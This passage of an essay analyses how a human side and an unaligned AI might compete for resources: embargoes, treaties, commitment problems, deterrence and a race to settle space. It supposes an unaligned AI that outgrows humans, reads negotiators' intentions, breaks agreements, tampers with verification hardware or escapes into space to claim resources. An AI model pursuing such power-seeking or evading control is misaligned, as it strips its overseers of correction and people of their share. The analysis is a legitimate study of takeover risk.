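In 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had imported most of its oil from the United States, and its leaders could see that their fuel reserves would run down and their navy would weaken every month. They could give up much of their conquest in Asia, or seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies and attack the American forces that might interfere. They chose war in December. Japan had other reasons to fight, but the case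 makes it hard to regard an embargo as a purely peaceful way to hold back a rival.

A partial embargo may be safer. The human side could keep selling the AI what it needed to maintain its existing industry but refuse to sell it the equipment it needed to expand. This would slow its growth without threatening its survival. The AI might still object, but it would have less reason to prefer an immediate war.

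### Agreeing on fixed shares

An agreement could, in principle, keep shares from drifting while using fewer resources than sabotage or an embargo. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful precedent because it fixed relative strength directly. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. It also limited aircraft carriers.

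Japan had wanted 70% of American tonnage but accepted 60%, partly because the Americans agreed not to build new fortifications on islands such as Guam and the Philippines. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. An AI might also be able to find out what human negotiators would settle for, while they would have a much harder time reading its intentions.

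The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Several navies then competed to build large cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to these smaller ships, but Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

Negotiators could limit battleships because the ships were enormous, took years to build and were easy to count. In an agreement with unaligned AI, chip factories and data centres would be the closest equivalent. MIRI favours limits on chip production and large concentrations of computing power for much the same reason. But better software can do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose both sides kept their chips at a ratio of 99 to 1, while the unaligned AI's software became 10% more efficient each year relative to the human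 side's. After about 48 years, the AI would get as much work out of its 1% as the human side got out of its 99%.

It is also unclear why the faster side would agree to fixed shares. The United States had by far the largest economy in 1922 and could have built more warships than Britain or Japan, but it accepted a limit because Congress didn't want to pay for a naval race. An unaligned AI might have a similar reason if competition were wasteful, but giving up a permanent share of the universe would be a much larger concession than limiting battleships.

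Suppose that without an agreement the two sides would end up with equal shares, and their competition would waste 20% of all resources. Each side would then have 40 of the original 100 units. An agreement that avoided the waste would have to give the AI at least 40 units, so the human side could get at most 60. If competition wasted nothing, the human side could get at most 50. Davidson thinks a natural bargain between trading partners would keep shares constant, but here the AI would have no reason to accept staying at 1% when it expected far more by waiting. To do better, the human side would need leverage from trade or a credible threat.

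In the "slowdown" ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, an American AI that serves humans bargains with a misaligned Chinese AI, which has less computing power and settles for a limited share of resources in space. Both countries also gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only an AI they jointly designed to uphold a treaty between them. Because the replacement is gradual, neither side can gain much by breaking the treaty partway through.

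This would be a big improvement over the naval treaty, which Japan could leave by giving notice. But the misaligned AI in the scenario is the weaker one and has a strong reason to accept a modest offer, whereas share drift concerns an AI that expects to become stronger. A fictional scenario also can't show whether anyone could make chips that a superhuman AI couldn't tamper with.

### Why a rising side's promises are hard to trust

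Even if both sides liked the terms of an agreement, the slower side might not trust its rival to keep it. This problem is central to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon explains that rational states might still fail to reach it because they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to a deal they would both prefer.

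The commitment problem can arise when power is shifting. In the example below, 100 units of resources are at stake, and a war would destroy 30 of them and leave the winner with the other 70. The human side would probably win a war now but lose one later. Multiplying its chance of winning by 70 gives the number of units it can expect from fighting.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human side's chance of winning a war | 80% | 30% |
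| What the human side expects from war | 56 | 21 |
| What unaligned AI expects from war | 14 | 49 |
| Human holdings under a peaceful deal that both prefer to war | 56 to 86 | 21 to 51 |

A deal that gave the human side 60 units and the AI 40 would be better for both than war now. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 49 units from fighting, so it would no longer accept 40. The human side could then negotiate for at most 51, which is less than the 56 it expected from an immediate war. So the human side might fight now, even though the war would destroy 30 of the 100 units.

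More generally, let $p_1$ be the human side's chance of winning now, $p_2$ its chance later, and $c$ the fraction of resources that a war would destroy. War now is better for the human side than any deal the AI would later accept if

$$(p_1 - p_2)(1 - c) > c$$

With $c = 0.3$, the human side's chance of winning has to fall by more than 43 percentage points. With $c$ at 0.5 or above, no possible fall is large enough.

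A stable standoff makes preventive war much less attractive, because $c$ would be very high. If war destroyed 90% of everything, the human side would expect only 8 units from fighting now, so it would prefer peace as long as it expected to keep more than that. A human side that started with 99 units might therefore put up with falling to 10, which gives the faster side a great deal of room to gain share.

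Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. One of his examples of the last kind is Czechoslovakia in 1938. Giving up its border defences made later resistance to Germany harder, so Germany could then demand more. Selling chipmaking machines to an unaligned AI could have the same effect.

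Slow change sometimes makes the problem easier. States benefit from their territory every year, so a rising state can give a declining one generous terms during the transition and still come out ahead. But if people mainly care about the final division of the universe, a few decades of generous terms are worth little to them. They would need something the AI couldn't take back once it was stronger.

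In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to people and AI. He thinks rapid improvements in AI could create commitment problems, and that dangerous misjudgements could arise because AI's abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to understand. He also worries that humans and AI would lack the shared focal points that help countries limit their conflicts, such as a river that both treat as a border. His proposed remedies include capping improvements in AI, measuring its abilities better, making it more like humans and letting it take part in democratic institutions.

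A cap on improvements would address the commitment problem most directly, because it would prevent the shift in power that makes future promises unreliable. But an unaligned AI would have to agree to the cap and obey it, and it could break that promise too. A role in democratic institutions might give the AI a reason to obey, although it might later want more votes if it grew faster than others.

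Researchers disagree about how likely states are to fight a preventive war over AI. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash examine what would make such a war more or less likely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the estimates and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

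Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival if AI made it overwhelmingly powerful. A public promise might work today because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But a state that no longer needed other countries would care much less about what they thought. Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't help much either, because an aggressive state would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to do what it wanted.

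They think a deposit is more promising. The rising side would hand over resources and get them back only if it kept its promise. An unaligned AI might have trouble making a large enough deposit. In the example above, an AI that agreed to take 40 units could later break the deal and demand up to 79, so the deposit would have to be worth more than the extra 39 units. But an AI that starts with 1% of resources has only one unit to deposit. It could promise to add more as it grew, but the human side would have the same reason to doubt that promise.

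Patell and Guest also consider making the forbidden action impossible. A developer might build AI systems that refuse to help with conquest and refuse to design successors without the same restriction. An unaligned AI might bind its own successors to a fixed share this way, if it could shape their goals better than people can now shape the goals of AI systems. The human side would then have to verify that the restriction worked and that the AI had no secret systems without it. Patell and Guest think such verification is extremely difficult even between states.

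An AI with fixed goals might be more predictable than a government, which would give it an advantage in making promises. Patell and Guest warn that a country's intentions can change when new leaders take over or when power changes existing leaders. But humans would need to know what the AI's goals were. The AI would also have reason to doubt human promises, since a new government could decide to destroy it while the human side was still stronger.

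### Whether a much smaller side can still deter

If threats, embargoes and agreements fail, the human side might end up with a small share of resources and need to protect what is left. Existing nuclear powers give some hope that it could. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, whereas such a country would once have been almost helpless without a powerful ally. He concludes that rapid economic growth from AI wouldn't by itself let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

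A shrinking side also offers less to steal. Suppose an attack would win the AI everything the human side owned, and both sides valued each unit of resources equally. The threat of retaliation would deter the AI if it expected to lose more units than it would gain. If the human side had 10 units out of 100, it would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 10 of the AI's 90 units, or about 11%. With 1 unit, it would have to threaten just over 1%. The human side can therefore threaten a smaller fraction of the AI's resources as its own share shrinks and still deter an attack.

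The richer side could respond by building defences. At the Pentagon's Cold War prices, if a human side with 10 units spent 1 on retaliatory forces, the AI could protect 70% of its industry for 3 of its 90 units. This would leave 27 units exposed, which is more than it could gain by attacking. The AI would have to protect almost 90% of its industry before it could gain more than it lost by attacking, and the last part would probably be the most expensive to protect.

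This calculation treats a destroyed unit as a permanent loss, which may be a serious mistake. If the AI's industry doubled every year, it could replace 27 of its 90 units in about six months. If it gained control of everything the human side owned, that delay might matter very little in the long run. People can't replace their dead this way, so the AI could threaten them with a loss they would regard as permanent. To deter a fast-growing AI, the human side would need to threaten something it couldn't rebuild, such as its last copies or resources that would be gone forever.

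A rival could also try to destroy the human side's weapons before they were used. Fearon doubts that AI could make such a strike reliable. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons and destroy them at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and the attacker couldn't test the whole operation in advance. Decoys would make the task harder, and even an AI that could read every message couldn't predict which route a general would choose by flipping a coin.

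He is equally sceptical of perfect defence. A country facing excellent missile defences could use weapons that change course unpredictably, launch underwater drones near ports or smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's territory beforehand. A poorer side can often afford these countermeasures, though having more hidden weapons could increase the risk of theft and accidents.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They point to new weapons such as better missile defences and cyberweapons, but put more weight on how quickly the state could develop further inventions. Each of Fearon's countermeasures is plausible, but he assumes the weaker side has time to adopt them. A slow loss of share gives the human side that time at first. If the AI later invents much faster, the human side may have to use a much smaller research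 budget to respond to weapons it didn't expect.

Fearon's argument is mainly about states that use AI against other states. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks this unlikely, and he says he has no considered view about AI systems that threaten security with goals of their own. The North Korean precedent depends on an enemy with cities it doesn't want to lose. An unaligned AI might have nothing comparable to lose, or it might have hardware that is even easier to find.

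The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that leaders may attack because they fear a rival is about to disarm them, even if the rival can't. A human side with a shrinking share would have good reason to fear this. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. The most dangerous period may therefore come while the slower side still has a deterrent but no longer expects to keep it.

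## How large the final loss could be

Share drift has to stop once the two sides have claimed all the matter and energy within reach, because neither can then expand into unclaimed resources. If conditions are also defence-dominant, neither can profitably take what the other holds, so each side's share stays close to what it was when they claimed the last unowned resources. The later that happens, the more share the human side will have lost to a lasting growth gap.

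### When growth runs out

A lot of growth could come first. Davidson notes in his Forethought article that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. An economy that captured all the Sun's energy would therefore have more than a billion times as much solar energy as one limited to Earth's sunlight, a gain of about 30 doublings. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a study of how advanced civilisations might compete to settle the universe, puts the number of reachable stars at roughly $10^{22}$. Going from one star to all of them would take another 73 doublings. If the human side started with 99% of resources and completed 10% fewer doublings than its rival over that whole range, it would end with about 7%.

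The last 73 doublings would be unlike the earlier ones, though. Nothing travels faster than light, so after $t$ years of expansion a civilisation can occupy a sphere with a radius of at most about $t$ light-years. The sphere's volume grows as $t^3$, so its growth rate is $3/t$, which is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Neither side can exceed that limit by saving more or spending less on safety. During this period a side gains share by reaching places first, so the growth gap on Earth is a poor guide to who will get most of the universe.

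Technology may also stop improving, and part of the drift could then reverse. Davidson expects a leading country to eventually reach the ultimate limits of technology, after which other countries could catch up. Suppose unaligned AI and the human side each own half of Earth's land and energy, but the AI's better designs let it produce nine times as much from its half. The human share of output is then 10%. Once the human side has copied the last useful design, its share returns to 50%. The human side wouldn't recover this way if it had fallen behind by selling land or consuming its capital, because it would own less.

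### Claims on resources nobody owns

Even that recovery fails if the AI uses its temporary lead to claim territory in space. If the two sides divided the solar system in proportion to their output while the AI was producing 90% of the total, the human side would get 10%, and would still have only 10% after it caught up in technology. Davidson makes this argument about countries. Dividing territory in proportion to current output doesn't increase the leader's share, but it can make a temporary lead permanent.

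The leader's share of resources might also exceed its share of world output. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take over 90% of the solar system's resources, and he leaves the question open. Moving first might bring a large advantage. Other countries could try to stop the leader because they foresee that winning would let it dominate them, but they would have less reason to if it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

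*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that economic power on Earth is only a means to power in space. No economy on Earth, it argues, could compete with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, so the owner of the swarm would control the future. If the human side held 90% of the sunlight that falls on Earth and unaligned AI held the rest of the Sun's output, the human side would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A 99% lead on Earth would then be worth very little unless humans used it to build the swarm or prevent the AI from building one.

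Humans might not try to settle space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that an AI that protects people may answer to a company, a police force, an army or a government. Settling space could be outside that organisation's mandate, or its leaders might not support it. An unaligned AI that escaped into space could then take the resources there, and the human side could lose most of its share even if its own AI was just as productive.

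Existing law offers little protection. Christiano argued that property rights in space are very weak, so people who fell far behind would probably lose their influence over the stars even while their own output grew. The economist Robin Hanson replied that nobody has defined such rights because almost nobody can use them yet, and that people will work harder to define and protect them once they become useful. He is probably right about the incentive, but if the two sides waited until then to negotiate, the AI might already hold much more than 1% and could demand better terms. *On owning galaxies* is more dismissive of the idea, and blames a lack of imagination for the belief that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies.

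### What a delay costs

Christiano doesn't think a late start in space would reduce the total by much, because astronomical events take billions of years, while human decisions might change the date of settlement by decades.

Sandberg's figures support him. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a probe that leaves today can never reach anything more than about 15 billion light-years away, measured in today's distances. Each year of delay brings this horizon closer by one light-year. A sphere with a radius of $L$ light-years loses about $3/L$ of its volume when its radius shrinks by one light-year. A one-year delay therefore puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, and a 50-year delay puts about one part in 100 million out of reach.

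Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) concluded in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that already spanned the stars would need only modest amounts of energy and resources to send self-copying probes to other galaxies, so the expense of the journey would not be a reason to hurry. Such a civilisation could spend decades improving its probes and lose almost nothing. But a commenter under the blog post *To reduce astronomical waste* objected that waiting works only for someone who is alone in the universe or can decide for everybody. Otherwise, rivals with different values can launch probes while the careful side is still doing research.

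If both sides' probes travel at the same top speed and unaligned AI launches 50 years before the human side, its probes arrive everywhere 50 years earlier. It could then claim the entire reachable universe except the territory the human side already holds. Without a rival, the same delay would lose the human side one part in 100 million.

A late start matters much less if the later probes are faster. By Sandberg's formula, a probe that leaves $d$ years late at speed $v_2$ overtakes one that left on time at speed $v_1$ if the distance $L$ is large enough:

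$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

A probe travelling a billion light-years at close to the speed of light can make up for a one-year delay by going faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. Making up for a 50-year delay takes about 50 billionths.

The early side would keep only what was close by. If its probes travelled at 90% of light speed and it had a 50-year lead, no later probe could beat it to anything within 450 light-years. At 99% of light speed, the distance would be almost 5,000 light-years. Both distances are tiny compared with 15 billion light-years. So launching early secures a large part of the universe only if the early probes are already about as fast as any probe can be, or if the early side uses its lead to build faster ones.

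It could do the latter by taking nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups want to reach a region 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources, sends its probes straight there at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can manage only 55% of light speed, so going straight there would take it 361 years. But if it first settles the stars close to home and uses their energy to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. Sandberg considers the richer group's plan a serious mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars itself. A human side that left the nearest stars alone because it was in no hurry would make the same mistake.

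### Whether the richer side would take everything

If two groups launch from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, Sandberg finds that the richer one gets everything. Suppose a group with resources $R$, measured as mass, converts all of them into $N$ probes of mass $m$ and the energy to launch them. The speed $v$ of the probes is then given by

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{Nm}, \qquad v = c\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}}$$

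where $c$ is the speed of light. A group with 1% more resources can send equally heavy probes to all the same places with a value of $\gamma$ that is 1% higher. If the poorer group's probes have $\gamma = 2$, or 87% of light speed, the richer group's reach a galaxy a billion light-years away almost 4 million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

If this result held, the human side's share could drift from 99% to 51% before the race without reducing what it finally held, but a further drift to 49% would leave it with almost nothing. The date of parity would then matter far more than the growth gap at any other time.

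Secrecy makes the result less extreme because the poorer side can send faster probes to a few targets that its rival can't predict. If the human side had 9% of resources and the AI spread its own evenly over all targets, humans could win almost 10% of the targets. An AI that also varied its spending unpredictably would keep the human share below that.

A common speed limit would have a similar effect. Once both sides' probes are as fast as they can be, extra resources go toward more probes instead of faster ones. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets, because one might arrive first if another fails on the way. Each side's prospects then depend on how many probes it can build, which brings the outcome closer to Davidson's proportional division. A winner-takes-all outcome is more likely if more resources keep making probes faster and neither side can hide what it is doing.

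### How much locust-like values would help

Carlsmith's "locusts", which would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, have the largest advantage if using more resources keeps increasing speed. Sandberg's work gives some reasons to doubt that it would. He estimates that the mass of a single solar system is enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. Even travelling at the speed of light would shorten the trip by less than 4%.

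A saving of 4% would still decide who arrived first, but probes may break if they go much faster. At these speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about $\gamma = 12$, or 99.7% of light speed, although a long thin probe could go faster. If both sides can reach such a limit, locusts gain no speed by burning galaxies, and the human side can match their speed while keeping nearly all of its resources.

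Sandberg therefore expects little waste from settling space, except that racers at the speed limit might buy enormous numbers of "lottery tickets". Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, however, says the amount of waste is unclear. It warns that in the worst case, a race for territory could use up much of the universe's value and favour locusts, even if nobody could conquer anyone else.

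Hanson has argued that settlers who expand in short hops would face evolutionary pressure to spend more and more of their resources on expansion, because those that did would found most of the later colonies. Sandberg notes that probes travelling directly between galaxies would go through few generations, which leaves less opportunity for such selection. An AI with a goal other than expansion might therefore keep that goal until the universe was full.

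In questions after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that locusts are a "weird edge case" and that he was cheating a little by choosing the values that would do best against humans. He also wondered whether "power maximizer" would be a better name. He still expects competition to push agents in that direction, since those that value power for its own sake may outcompete the rest. This seems plausible. It means that a long contest could produce full locusts, but it gives no reason to expect the first unaligned AI to be one.

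### Whether each side could hold its territory

Shares freeze only if owners can keep what they have claimed, and distance should make that much easier between galaxies. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. Someone there who fired a powerful laser at the Milky Way would be aiming at where things were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could destroy a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that changed course at random.

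A projectile could steer towards its target, but at 90% of light speed, the light from its launch would arrive almost 280,000 years before it did. The defenders wouldn't have to destroy it, because a small push would make it miss. An invading fleet would have to slow down, which would take a lot of energy and make it very easy to see.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a claimed resource, partly because the owner could destroy it before an invader got any use out of it. That threat should deter an invader that wants resources, but not one that mainly wants to hurt the owner or remove it as a rival.

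*Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) supports the opposite view of fighting in space. It argues that an attacker could send asteroids from several directions without warning, and that the victim might be unable to retaliate or to know who was responsible. The two views are partly compatible because they apply to different distances. Within one solar system, light takes only minutes or hours to travel between the two sides, so an attacker's information is recent and the defenders have little time to respond. The human side and unaligned AI would start out in the same solar system, so they might have to survive an offence-dominant period before either was spread out enough to be safe.

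Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours defence. One commenter under his talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80%, reasoning that whoever reaches a resource first can protect it with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. The commenter concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but also mentioned a serious counterargument. The most efficient structures may be too large to dodge an attack, in which case owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety.

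The commenter's 20% figure counts losses from conquest, not from share drift. It assumes that the human side loses everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. But a successful defence protects only what a side has already claimed. If the human side had claimed half of the universe before shares froze, and had an 80% chance of keeping it, it could expect to end up with 40% of the total, an expected loss of 60%. If it had claimed 9%, it could expect to end up with about 7%.

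It also leaves out vacuum decay, the hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached, because nobody would gain resources from it. The commenter thought there was around a 40% chance that someone could cause it, and Forethought cites an estimate of about 25%. If either estimate is roughly right, the human side would need a way to prevent it everywhere.

Forethought suggests one way of doing this, which is to send a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe. A government couldn't police another galaxy from a distance, because news of a crime might take millions of years to arrive. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than the colony it travelled with. It would enforce property rights, prevent acts that could destroy the universe or cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It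 could also enforce limits on wasteful racing.

If both sides accepted such a system before launching their first fast probes, they could settle their shares by agreement, and locusts would gain nothing by burning galaxies. But a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once, and bad rules might become permanent. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. An unaligned AI that expected to win the race would also have little reason to agree.

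### What a smaller share is worth

Humans could lose most of their share of resources and still have far more than they started with. Suppose total resources grow a millionfold, from 100 units to 100 million, while the human share falls from 99% to 9%. Human resources would grow from 99 units to 9 million, an increase of about 91,000 times. If humans had kept their 99% share, they would have 99 million units. How bad the loss is depends on what people want resources for.

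The table compares three ways value could depend on resources. In the first row, value rises in proportion to resources, as it might for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. In the middle row, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. In the last row, value levels off. It equals $x/(x + 1{,}000)$ with $x$ units of resources, so 1,000 units give people half of everything they could want, and more resources soon make little difference.

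| How value depends on resources | Value with 99 units | With 9 million | With 99 million | Value lost because the share fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 99 | 9 million | 99 million | 91% |
| One point per doubling | 0 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 17% |
| Levels off | 0.09 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.01% |

For someone who values outcomes in proportion to the resources they control, losing half of their share always means losing half the value, however large the total is. They can therefore see an event as the loss of nearly everything when someone whose goals take few resources to satisfy sees it as a triumph.

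Hanson's attitude fits the bottom row. When Christiano described humans gradually losing control to AI, Hanson answered that the fear of falling behind in relative wealth is very old. He has compared a future among much more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. He thinks even a modest retirement income could buy a comfortable place in such a rich universe, though perhaps not a central one.

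Dai concluded that Hanson cares mostly about whether humans keep that income or lose all property rights, while Dai and Christiano care more about whether human values have a central influence on the universe. With 9 million units, humans could retire in great comfort but have very little say over how the other 91% was used.

This is also why Dai found Christiano too glib about one-time losses. In Christiano's example, the AI ends up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. If value is proportional to influence, the human side would have lost about an eleventh of the value it could have had. Dai argues that if people would wish, after reflection, that they had given the long term more weight, a loss like this matters a great deal even if it never grows.

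The size of the loss also depends on what the AI does with its share. If each unit in the AI's hands is worth a fraction $w$ of what it would be worth in human hands, and value is proportional to resources, then a human share of $s$ gives a total value of

$$s + (1 - s)w$$

relative to a universe in which humans own everything. With a human share of 9%, the total is 9% if the AI's part is worthless and about 55% if it is half as good as the human part. Carlsmith thinks that even locusts might not be worthless. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. He considers this an open question, and still finds it plausible that a world of unrestrained competition would be extremely bad.

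The value $w$ could also be negative, in which case people who care about what happens everywhere could lose more than the resources they fail to get. If the AI's activities caused so much suffering that each unit of its resources did a tenth as much harm as a human unit did good, the harm from its 91% share would slightly outweigh the good from a human share of 9%. Defence dominance would make this worse, because the human side could not intervene.

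People with different goals may therefore want different policies. Suppose the human side could either keep 99% of the resources in the example, with a 5% risk of losing them all, or keep 9% with no risk. Someone whose goals level off should take the secure 9%, giving up about 0.01% of the possible value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. Someone with proportional goals should take the risk, because it yields an average of 94 million units, more than ten times the secure 9 million.
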